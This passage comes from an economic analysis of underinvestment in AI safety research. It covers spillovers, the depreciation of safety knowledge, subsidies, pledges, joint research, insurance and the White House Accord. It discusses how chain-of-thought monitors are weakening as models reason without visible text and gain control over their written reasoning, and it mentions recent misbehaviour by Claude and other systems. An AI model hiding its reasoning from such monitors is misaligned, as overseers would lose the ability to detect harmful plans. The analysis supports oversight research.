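Limited access also restricts research on chain-of-thought monitoring. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares what AI companies let their customers see. OpenAI gives them summaries of its models' reasoning but not the original text, and Anthropic by default shows no reasoning for its Fable and Mythos models. A university group can learn how to build a monitor but cannot fully test one on the models that matter most.

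Other safety tools may never leave the company. In October 2026 Anthropic completed an automated system for finding weaknesses in its safeguards against biological-weapons misuse (Anthropic, *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, 2026). The public benefits if Claude becomes harder to misuse, but other developers benefit directly only if Anthropic shares the method or what it learned.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* still gives general reasons to expect large spillovers. Economists find spillovers more often with intangible assets, such as algorithms, than with other assets, and most of what safety researchers produce is intangible. The article predicts the worst undersupply in exploratory research, such as work on AI systems with mathematically verifiable safety guarantees, rather than in small improvements to RLHF. It infers this from the economics of research and does not estimate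 how much of the benefit goes to others.

The group's benefit from a contribution depends on how much of it other developers can use. If each of the others can use a fraction s of what one developer adds, and all n developers value it equally, a unit is worth 1 + (n − 1)s times as much to the group as to its contributor. With five developers, the group's benefit is five times the contributor's if everything spills over, three times if half does, and 1.4 times if a tenth does. A published idea such as RLHF is near the top of that range, and a tool trained on one company's model is near the bottom. Rivals also have less reason to cut their own work in response to a contribution they can barely use.

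### Does safety knowledge wear out?

The best evidence of depreciation concerns chain-of-thought monitoring. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that leading models had little control over what their written reasoning showed, and called this reassuring. By November, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI expected monitoring to become harder as developers build more intelligent systems.

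Researchers studied two warning signs: how well a model solves problems without writing out its reasoning, and how much it can control the reasoning it does write. Models that predict text better after the first stage of training also reason better without writing, and some changes to a model's architecture improve this ability too. Later training by trial and error, and training on text written by other models, can increase a model's control over its written reasoning.

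The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found a similar trend when it tested leading models before their release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

Anthropic's interpretability team has already changed its research in response. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the team used to aim mainly at a full understanding of how neural networks work, but now concentrates on research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that the team fears that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning will catch fewer problems, because more of the thinking happens internally. The team also needs to investigate recent cases in which Claude and other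 systems misbehaved.

This evidence suggests depreciation but does not establish a rate. Wang and colleagues call their two warning signs imperfect proxies. A model might become twice as good at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, while a monitor still caught nearly every harmful plan because such plans needed long written reasoning. A small improvement might also be enough to make a monitor unreliable. Lindsey's account describes a decision about priorities, and a team can drop a research programme whose earlier results are still useful.

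There is also no settled baseline for measuring a decline. According to UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), many monitoring techniques are new and researchers do not yet understand their limits well.

Some of the loss may be repairable. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) further trained three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, rewarding reasoning that was informative about the model's final output. All three became easier to monitor. The researchers had degraded these models on purpose, so the result may not carry over to a leading commercial model. If it does, developers could restore part of the stock at a modest cost instead of replacing it.

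Safety methods lose their value at different rates, so even a good estimate of that rate for chain-of-thought monitoring would cover only one method. RLHF is still in use nine years after the 2017 paper on it, while a translator trained for one model loses most of its purpose when the developer retires that model.

The theory's predictions depend heavily on the missing number. The next table adds a faster rate of depreciation to the two earlier versions of the five-party example. The half-life is the time it takes a piece of knowledge to lose half its usefulness.

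| Yearly rate of depreciation | Half-life | Efficient stock | Committed plans | Stock-dependent strategies | Dynamic share of shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 14 years | 98.0 | 90.9 | 83.0 | 52% |
| 0.2 | 3.5 years | 83.3 | 50.0 | 44.1 | 15% |
| 0.5 | 1.4 years | 47.6 | 15.4 | 14.6 | 2% |

If safety methods typically last little more than a year, dynamic free-riding hardly matters in this example, even though the parties reach less than a third of the efficient stock. If the methods typically last more than a decade, dynamic free-riding accounts for about half of the shortfall. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 does not rule out either case.

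Developers could publish the figures needed to narrow the range. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) divides successful monitoring into five conditions that must all hold, and proposes an indicator for each. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) calls for every leading company to follow OpenAI in showing how its models' ability to predict text relates to the length of the tasks they can complete without written reasoning. Repeating these measurements over several generations of models would give at least a rough rate for this one method.

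### Depreciation that developers cause themselves

The models treat depreciation as a fixed rate that no party controls. In AI, developers influence the rate through the systems they choose to build. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that safety researchers believe OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote a 2025 paper that urged developers to consider how their decisions affect monitoring.

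A developer that makes such a choice weakens monitoring mainly on its own models. But if the new design performs better, rivals may adopt it to keep up, which would make the shared knowledge of how to read a model's reasoning less useful to everyone. A developer can therefore shrink the usable stock of knowledge without withdrawing anything it contributed, and the standard models do not include this kind of harm.

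Safety knowledge can also fall behind without losing any of its original usefulness. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that rapid progress in AI capabilities has outpaced several practices for managing risk. When knowledge falls behind because the need for safety has grown, a further unit is worth more, so each party has a stronger reason to contribute. Faster depreciation has the opposite effect, because it makes a unit worth less to whoever adds it. Both may be happening, and a general statement that safety is lagging does not distinguish between them.

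### Can contributors see the stock and one another's effort?

Anyone can read published papers and code, so contributors can see much of the stock of knowledge, but they know much less about how hard each of the others is working. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that the public cannot see what happens inside AI companies, and proposes regular figures on how they divide their computing power, among other things.

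The following figures count different things and cannot be added together.

| Measure | Figure | How it was counted |
|---|---|---|
| Safety staff in 2022 | About 300 technical, 100 non-technical | One analyst's estimate of full-time equivalents |
| Safety staff in 2025 | About 600 technical, 500 non-technical | The same analyst's updated estimate |
| METR staff in August 2026 | 35 | Press report on one organisation |
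| Safety's share of Anthropic's research computing power | About 6% | Company estimate for one week in July 2026 |
| First round of the Alignment Project | More than £27 million | Awards by one international fund |

The staff estimates come from *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025), which counts people at organisations that work on AI safety. Technical staff doubled in three years, growing by an average of about 26 per cent a year. The technical count includes people who work on security, robustness and misuse as well as alignment, so a narrower definition would give a smaller number.

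METR is an independent organisation that tests leading AI models. Its staff figure comes from 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of a *Business Insider* report.

Anthropic estimated that safety work used 6 per cent of its computing power for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026). The total excludes computing power used to serve customers. In Gan's scenario, safety gets 5 per cent of all computing power and capability research gets 50 per cent, so safety gets about 9 per cent of the research total. Anthropic's estimate is lower, but one week at one company is weak evidence about the industry.

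Comparable totals for spending and papers are harder to establish. A fund's awards don't include what companies spend on their own safety teams. A count of papers would miss unpublished work and give a small refinement the same weight as a method that every developer adopts.

Gan notes that outsiders can detect and measure computing power, and that cloud providers can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one. Even with better access, it would be harder to tell safety research from capability research, and honest safety research can also make models more capable. Announcements are a weak substitute for access. In 2023 OpenAI pledged to spend, over four years, 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then on aligning superhuman AI, but it later disbanded the team responsible for that problem.

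Even invited reviewers may see only what a company shows them. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's August risk report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR. They relied entirely on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact or veto their review, but made no redactions. Anthropic has since announced plans to place outside evaluators inside the company with much wider access.

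Dynamic free-riding requires only that parties can see the stock of knowledge. If each party is to contribute only as long as the others do, they must also be able to see individual effort. AI developers may therefore know enough to rely on one another's published work, but not enough to notice when one of them stops doing its fair share.

### Has one party's safety work reduced another's?

None of the cases above shows that one party's safety work led another to do less. The Google DeepMind team responded to a rival's success by doing more work of a similar kind. Anthropic's interpretability team worked harder on new ways to monitor models as the old one weakened, which resembles a strategy of contributing more when the stock is low. But the team was reacting to a problem with Anthropic's own models, not to another party's contribution.

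A party can also drop a topic without doing less for safety. Nanda and colleagues choose problems by comparative advantage, so a strong tool from Anthropic might lead them to work on something else. Suppose a developer has ten people building evaluations and ten studying interpretability when a rival publishes an excellent set of evaluations. If four people move from evaluations to interpretability, the developer has avoided duplicating work. If they move to capability research instead, the rival's contribution has crowded out safety work. The evaluation team shrinks from ten to six in both cases, so its size alone doesn't show whether safety work was crowded out.

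The growth of the field doesn't show whether free-riding models fit AI safety research either. The number of technical staff doubled between 2022 and 2025 while the stock of knowledge also grew, so contributions did not fall as the stock rose. But AI systems became far more capable in those years, which gave everyone more reason to work on safety. Staff numbers might have risen even faster if nobody had relied on other people's work.

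Crowding out could easily be too small to notice. In the five-party example with depreciation of 0.2, if one party suddenly raises the stock by a tenth, each of the others cuts its yearly contribution by only about 4 per cent. Rough annual estimates could not reveal a change of that size in a field whose technical staff grows by about 26 per cent a year.

### What else could explain a shortfall?

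The next table compares dynamic free-riding with five other explanations. It treats each as if it acted alone, although several probably operate at once.

| Explanation | If a rival publishes a close substitute | If the others commit to their current budgets | Where the shortage should be worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic free-riding | Less safety work in total | More work at once | Lasting knowledge that everyone can use |
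| Static free-riding | Less safety work in total | No change | Any knowledge that everyone can use |
| Low concern | No change | No change | Everywhere, including a company's own safeguards |
| Scarce talent | Researchers move to other safety problems | Little change | Funded jobs with too few suitable applicants |
| Competition | Depends on the effect on the race | Little change | Work that delays a release |
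| Product improvement | More work if customers still want better products | Little change | Rare disasters that customers do not notice |

Low concern is hard to reconcile with what people in the industry say. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter warning that AI might be advancing faster than people can control it, according to 金融界. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how the heads of leading companies called for slower development in September. Such statements are easy to make, and a company's leaders may worry more than its investors. Still, free-riding requires concern, because a party that places no value on safety has no reason to rely on others to provide it.

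A shortage of talent appears to limit at least one important organisation. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, says it can raise the money it needs but cannot find enough people, even though it offers up to $503,000 a year. Neither kind of free-riding directly explains why well-funded jobs stay empty, but free-riding could still cause the shortage indirectly. Training a safety researcher takes time and money, and the researcher may then leave for another employer, so each organisation would rather hire people someone else has trained. AI companies also compete for the same people to work on capabilities, which links the shortage to the race.

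Competition best explains why developers might neglect work that nobody else can do for them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites reports that leading companies rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities, or ran them only after releasing a model. A developer cannot rely on a rival to test its unreleased model, so pressure to release sooner explains this behaviour better than free-riding on a shared stock of knowledge does.

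Some safety research is plentiful because it has commercial value. According to the same article, a company whose models stopped inventing facts would gain a large advantage over its competitors, so companies have good reason to work on the problem. RLHF also had commercial value, because it made chatbots more pleasant to use as well as safer. Companies invested heavily in it even though rivals could easily copy the basic idea. The incentive to free-ride was evidently too weak to prevent investment where the private reward was large.

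Customers seldom choose a product because it makes a rare catastrophe slightly less likely. In a survey cited in the article, 70 per cent of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to receive more or much more priority. When the question also gave biased AI systems as an example of what such research covers, about the same share wanted more or much more priority, but fewer chose "much more". According to the article, this suggests that research on catastrophic risks is especially neglected. Weak customer demand could explain that neglect, but free-riding could explain it equally well, because protection against a shared catastrophe is a public good.

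Two kinds of research would help separate these explanations. The first reduces catastrophic risk but works only on the models of the company that does it, such as a translator trained for one model. Its technical benefits are hard for rivals to copy, although everyone gains if that model causes no disaster. The second kind is valued by customers, but rivals can copy it immediately. If companies neglect the first and fund the second, their products' commercial value probably matters more than knowledge spillovers. If they do the reverse, free-riding on others' research is the more likely cause.

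### What data would tell the explanations apart?

The unexpected release of a tool that other developers or institutes had planned to build would offer a useful test. Researchers could compare how many people and how much computing power each of the others assigned to that problem before and after the release, using similar safety problems without a new tool as controls. They would also need each organisation's total safety effort, to distinguish people who moved to another safety problem from people who left safety altogether. The release would have to be unexpected because anyone who anticipated it might have stopped working on the problem months earlier.

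This test would detect crowding out, but it would not separate static from dynamic free-riding, because in both a party does less once another has provided what it wanted. Only dynamic free-riding depends on how others will react later, so the best evidence would come from a change in those reactions while the current stock and everyone's current spending stay the same.

A funder that replaces yearly budget reviews with a fixed five-year commitment makes such a change. In the five-party example, each party contributes 1.76 units a year when all five respond to the stock. If four of them permanently committed to contributing that amount, the fifth would immediately raise its own contribution to about 2.20 units, an increase of a quarter. A party that free-rides only in the static sense would not change its contribution, because the others would be giving the same amount as before. The increase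 is also much larger than the 4 per cent cut that follows an addition to the stock, so it would be easier to detect.

Real commitments would make the comparison harder to interpret, because a five-year promise may also lead other funders to give more by persuading them that a problem is serious. Researchers could check for this by comparing durable work with short-lived work on the same problem. Dynamic free-riders should increase mainly the durable work, because others have more time to react to it. Funders who had simply become more worried would not have that reason to favour durable work.

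For companies, the necessary records would be dated figures on safety staff and computing power, divided by topic and collected in the same way at each company. They would need to cover unpublished projects and abandoned plans, since a company that never starts a project because it expects a rival to do it publishes no paper on it. Anthropic's weekly estimate is a start, but it gives a single total for safety and covers only one company.

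## Which arrangements could reduce the shortfall?

No single arrangement removes every cause of the shortfall. An organization that commits to a five-year budget can reassure other contributors that it won't cut back when they do more, but it still has no reason to consider how much its work benefits them. An audit can reveal that a company ignores its own safety rules, but the audit may not produce any knowledge that another company could use.

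| Arrangement | Problem it addresses | Does it add to shared knowledge? |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-year funding commitment | Others' reactions to a larger stock | Yes, if the funded work is public |
| Subsidy | Benefits that go to others, and their reactions | Yes, if it pays for public work |
| Matching or milestone funding | Fear of paying alone or for unfinished work | Yes |
| Enforced minimum contribution | Very low contributions | Yes, up to the minimum |
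| Public record of cooperation | Lack of trust | Indirectly |
| Long agreement between states | Weaker bargaining position after investing | Indirectly |
| Joint research | Duplicated work and uncompensated benefits | Yes, at least among members |
| Shared insurer | Benefits that go to other developers | Partly; it also checks conduct |
| White House Accord | Weak controls inside companies | Little; it mainly checks conduct |

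### Long-term funding commitments

If one of the five parties in the earlier example permanently committed to its usual 1.76 units a year, the stock would rise from 44.1 to 45.1, because the other four would no longer expect it to cut back and would contribute slightly more. If each party committed to the plan that suited it best, the stock would reach 50. Commitment alone can't raise the stock to the efficient level of 83.3, because it removes only the dynamic part of the shortfall.

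A commitment also has to last about as long as the knowledge it pays for. A method that loses 5 per cent of its usefulness a year keeps 78 per cent of it when a five-year commitment ends, so its builder still has reason to worry about what the funder will do next. The longest commitments are therefore most useful for the most durable work.

OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20 per cent of its computing power to alignment research shows how a promise can fail. The company set up a team for this research under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Jeremy Kahn reported in *Fortune* that month, citing unnamed sources, that it had never received anything close to 20 per cent and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests.

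The pledge was weak from the start because OpenAI both made it and decided on each request for computing power, and published no yearly schedule or accounts that outsiders could check. The pledge also covered a fixed amount of computing power, not a share of future growth. If OpenAI's total had doubled every year, the pledged share would have fallen from 20 per cent to little more than 1 per cent after four years.

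A pledge is more credible if the money or computing power leaves the donor's control. A company could transfer these resources in advance to an independent institute, or sign contracts that let the recipients sue if it stops providing them. An outside auditor could publish how much the recipients had used. These measures would make it hard for the company to move computing power back to a commercial model when a competitor pulls ahead.

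Fixed funding commitments would make it hard to respond when a new generation of models defeats existing safety methods. A funder can keep some flexibility by tying extra money to an outside event, such as the failure of a widely used monitoring method, instead of to the size of the stock of safety knowledge. Other contributors could then add to the stock without expecting the funder to give less.

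### Subsidies

A subsidy of the right size can eliminate the shortfall. *Dynamic Voluntary Provision of Public Goods and Optimal Steady-State Subsidies* (Yanase, 2006) derives rules for subsidies that bring a privately provided stock to its efficient steady state. The rule is simple when contributors commit to their plans in advance, but it depends in a complicated way on the features of the economy when they adjust their contributions in response to the stock.

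The five-party example shows why. Under committed plans, each party counts a fifth of the group's benefit, so a government that pays four-fifths of everyone's costs corrects the problem exactly. It doesn't need to know how quickly knowledge depreciates or how much the parties discount the future. If the parties follow linear stock-dependent strategies, the right subsidy must also offset their reactions:

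| Yearly depreciation | Subsidy under committed plans | Subsidy under stock-dependent strategies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 80% of costs | 98% of costs |
| 0.2 | 80% of costs | 92% of costs |
| 0.5 | 80% of costs | 85% of costs |

By lowering the cost of contributing, a subsidy makes parties adjust their effort more sharply to the existing stock of safety knowledge. At a depreciation rate of 0.2 and without a subsidy, each party cuts its yearly contribution by 0.017 units for every extra unit in the stock. With an 80 per cent subsidy, the cut rises to 0.054 units.

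A government is unlikely to know the depreciation rate of safety knowledge well enough to choose between 85 and 98 per cent, but it can do some good without being exact. In the middle row, the simple 80 per cent rule would raise the stock from 44.1 to 72.9, closing almost three-quarters of the gap.

Deciding what counts as safety research would be harder. If the government covers almost all of the cost, a company has a strong incentive to relabel ordinary product development as safety research. The government could reduce this problem by paying only for methods, data and code that the company releases, but that would exclude useful work that is too dangerous to publish.

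### Contributions that depend on what others give

Matching contracts address the fear of being the only one to contribute. In the static example, three parties each have a benefit of 4√G and together provide 4 units, although 36 would be efficient. Suppose they sign a contract under which each contributes the lowest amount any of them offers. An extra unit from one party now brings two more from the others, so each offers 12 and the total reaches 36.

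Getting all three parties to sign is difficult. If one stays out, the other two will contribute 8 each, for a total of 16. The outsider then gets a benefit of 16 without contributing, whereas as a member it would have been left with 12 after contributing its share. The other two could threaten to cancel the contract unless it joins, but they wouldn't want to carry out the threat, because each gets 8 with the contract and would get only 6.67 if all three returned to equal shares of the static total.

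A less demanding agreement may attract more members. Colombo and colleagues compare strict agreements, which jointly set every member's contribution, with looser ones, which let members choose their own. Joining has a fixed cost, such as the cost of setting up a research laboratory. Under some conditions, the looser agreement attracts enough extra contributors to increase total contributions and leave the group better off. Members still free-ride on one another, so it is a second-best solution.

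Milestone funding instead rewards finishing, which can lead parties to work harder as completion approaches. In the earlier two-party project, the parties could finish in a single round if completion was worth an extra 4 to each. If completion brought no such benefit, a funder could promise each party 4 for finishing. The funder would pay a total of 8 for a project that costs 20, and nothing if the parties failed to finish it.

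Milestones work badly if people can meet them without solving the problem. A team that gets paid when its monitoring tool passes a test may build a tool that passes that test but does little else. Funders can keep some tests secret and pay a second team to repeat the work. Exploratory research is better suited to ordinary grants, because nobody can describe its milestones in advance.

### When a minimum contribution weakens cooperation

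A law or contract could require every developer to contribute a minimum amount. In a static model, a minimum above what the parties would choose separately makes the group better off. *Minimum Contribution Requirement in an Infinitely Repeated Public Goods Game* (İriş, 2025) finds that a minimum can do harm when the parties interact repeatedly and have voluntarily agreed to give more than it requires.

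The parties in this model keep to their agreement because, if anyone breaks it, all of them permanently stop cooperating. With a required minimum, a party that breaks the agreement gains less, because it must still contribute the minimum. But it also loses less afterwards, because everyone else must contribute the minimum too. İriş finds that the second effect is stronger when the minimum lies between what the parties would contribute without cooperating and what they have agreed to contribute.

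In an example with one of the benefit functions that İriş studies, five parties each get a benefit of 10 times the natural logarithm of their total contribution. Without cooperation, each gives 2 units per round, while the efficient amount is 10 each. They have agreed to give 9 each, so each gets a payoff of 29.1 per round.

| Enforced minimum | Payoff if cooperation breaks down | Lowest discount factor that sustains 9 each |
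|---|---|---|
| None | 21.0 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 21.0 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 26.0 | 0.55 |
| 6 | 28.0 | 0.69 |
| 8 | 28.9 | 0.81 |

A minimum of 2 helps because it limits what a party can save by breaking the agreement and does not soften the punishment. Higher minimums make cooperation harder. Parties with a discount factor of 0.6 can keep to 9 units with a minimum of 4 but not with a minimum of 6.

That is a weak argument against minimums for AI developers. If the parties gave only the minimum of 6, each would get 28.0 per round, a little below 29.1 and well above the 21.0 they would get with no minimum and no cooperation. İriş's warning matters most where generous voluntary cooperation already exists and depends on the threat of collapse. For more general preferences, İriş shows that a minimum could help or hinder cooperation.

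### A record of past cooperation

Cooperation can also grow without threats. In Benchekroun and Long's *The Build-up of Cooperative Behavior among Non-cooperative Agents* (2006), selfish parties repeatedly contribute to a public good that doesn't last. They base their contributions on a "stock of cooperation", a rough measure of how cooperative everyone has been. This stock grows when they contribute and fades as they forget. Nobody benefits from it directly, but parties contribute more when it is high because they expect the others to do the same.

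Contributions rise gradually to a steady level if the parties start with little trust, and fall towards it if they start with a great deal. The highest level the parties can sustain lies between what they would give in a static game and the efficient amount. Two groups with the same resources and preferences can therefore end up contributing different amounts because only one of them pays attention to its history.

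For AI safety, such a record might be regular figures on the methods each developer has released and the staff and computing power it has assigned to shared work. The theory doesn't explain why developers would start to base their decisions on these figures. Benchekroun and Long leave that question open but suggest that education and culture may play a part. Battaglini and colleagues' experiment provides some support for the idea, since students gave more after their group had given more. But a company under pressure to release a product may not care much about its competitors' past contributions.

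### Why states may need longer agreements

States that expect to negotiate again also face what economists call a hold-up problem. In *Climate Contracts* (2012), the economist Bård Harstad studied countries that pollute, invest in cleaner technology and sign agreements that limit emissions but not investment. A country that has invested can cut its emissions cheaply, so the others will ask it to accept larger cuts at the next negotiation. Because each country expects to lose part of the return on its investment this way, it invests less.

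The same could happen with safety rules. Suppose a state can spend 7 on expertise that will lower its cost of meeting an international standard by 1 a year for ten years. At the next negotiation, the other states will demand concessions worth half the remaining savings. If the current agreement has two years left, the state keeps 2 from those years and 4 from the other eight. That total of 6 is less than the 7 it would spend, so it loses by investing. If the agreement has six years left, the state keeps 8 and invests.

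Harstad found that countries invest too little under short agreements and when an agreement is about to expire. In *The Dynamics of Climate Agreements* (2016), he found that a short agreement can even leave countries worse off than no agreement. The best agreement is longer and stricter when others can easily copy a country's technology, as they often can with published safety research.

Hold-up is probably worst for expertise that a state can't easily pass on, such as the skills of experienced inspectors. If a state publishes a method that lowers everyone's costs equally, the others have no special reason to demand more from that state, and ordinary free-riding is the bigger concern.

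An agreement can last ten years even in a field where a test can become obsolete within months, because states can renegotiate its terms, including the technical rules, before it expires. If the talks fail, the old terms remain in force. Harstad finds that a suitably strict agreement can produce efficient investment if countries can renegotiate it in this way.

### Joint research and competition law

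AI companies can share the cost of safety research by doing it together. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists several ways to do this, including testing one another's models, reporting accidents and near misses, exchanging alignment methods, pooling computing power and building models specifically for safety tests. All of these can add to shared knowledge. Felstead also lists an agreement to pause development when a model crosses a danger threshold, but a pause produces knowledge only if researchers make use of it.

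AI companies already cooperate on safety to some extent. OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models in a 2025 pilot. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Google, Meta and Microsoft, supports independent research through a safety fund and runs an information-sharing scheme. In September 2026, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks (Kitson 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*).

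Competition law (antitrust law in the United States) may discourage deeper cooperation. It restricts agreements between competitors that raise prices, limit output or divide up a market. Even sharing a safety report could create legal risk if it revealed to a rival what an unreleased model can do and when it will be ready. Felstead argues that the possibility of a case can deter companies even if they would win.

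*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes a case in which four consumers accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of agreeing to slow AI development. The complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that coordinating the pace of development would require an antitrust waiver.

AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep out competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) likewise calls it a ruse.

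Joint research doesn't depend on the outcome of that dispute. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) about slowing or coordinating the release of new capabilities, which is much closer to a limit on output than publishing a monitoring method is. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law leaves companies more room for collective safety work than the debate suggests. Gan cites Justice Department guidance under which authorities weigh the benefits of qualifying research ventures and standard-setting against the harm to competition.

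Companies could reduce the legal risk further by publishing the results of their joint research and keeping prices and launch dates out of their discussions. Publication would also let universities and smaller developers use the methods. But a member of the venture could still send its least experienced researchers and keep its best ideas for itself. Preventing this would require members to pledge fixed contributions, which would have the same credibility problems as any other pledge.

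### A shared insurer

An insurer that covers several developers has a reason to pay for research that benefits all of them. Suppose a new safety method costs $10 million to develop and would reduce expected losses at each of five developers by $4 million. No developer would pay for it alone, and neither would an insurer that covered only one of them. An insurer that covered all five would save $20 million in expected claims.

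*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, written by an employee of a company that insures AI, proposes an arrangement of this kind, in which a specialised insurer covers a few major developers for catastrophic risks. Ideally the insurer would be a mutual, owned by the companies it insures. The paper says this is unlikely to happen without government intervention and suggests a law requiring developers to buy such cover. A developer could not meet the requirement through an insurer that it alone owns.

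Insurance can also make companies less careful, because someone else pays for part of the damage. Insurers have sometimes underpriced coverage to win customers, or encouraged box-ticking instead of real precautions. A shared insurer can counter this by charging riskier developers more, making developers bear part of each loss, and inspecting their safety practices. It adds to shared knowledge only if it also funds research or shares what it learns from one developer with the others.

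An insurer also has no financial incentive to reduce damage above the policy limit. If a policy pays at most $10 billion, the insurer saves nothing when research reduces the damage from a possible disaster from $100 billion to $50 billion without making the disaster less likely. It would also save nothing by preventing a catastrophe that left nobody to claim, though the same research might prevent smaller losses that it would have covered. Insurance therefore suits serious but survivable accidents better than the worst risks.

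### The White House Accord

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI business, now part of SpaceX. President Trump said the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The Accord calls for each company to have internal controls on its models, a team to make sure the controls work, an external auditor and an independent board committee.

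The companies set dates for these commitments at a meeting with the administration on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | Commitment | How it could add to shared knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | If the team publishes its methods |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | If the auditor can share general lessons |
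| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap for technical safety controls | If the roadmap explains how the controls work |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | If other companies can read and use them |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance | Hardly at all |

The controls are meant to check, among other things, that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Such checks could prevent harm at the company that carries them out. But the Accord doesn't require companies either to fund research that others can use or to publish their audit results.

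The commitments are voluntary and carry no penalties. The companies have to hire auditors by the end of December, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. In Gan's model, racing developers would also offset part of any improvement in safety by going faster. The dates do make it easier to see whether a company has kept its word, which was hard to do with OpenAI's 2023 pledge. The Accord's text also leaves open the possibility of turning its steps into law.

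According to Gan, the signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards and best practices. This less prominent commitment may be the agreement's most promising contribution to shared knowledge. If the signatories publish the tests and methods behind those standards, other developers can use them without repeating the work.
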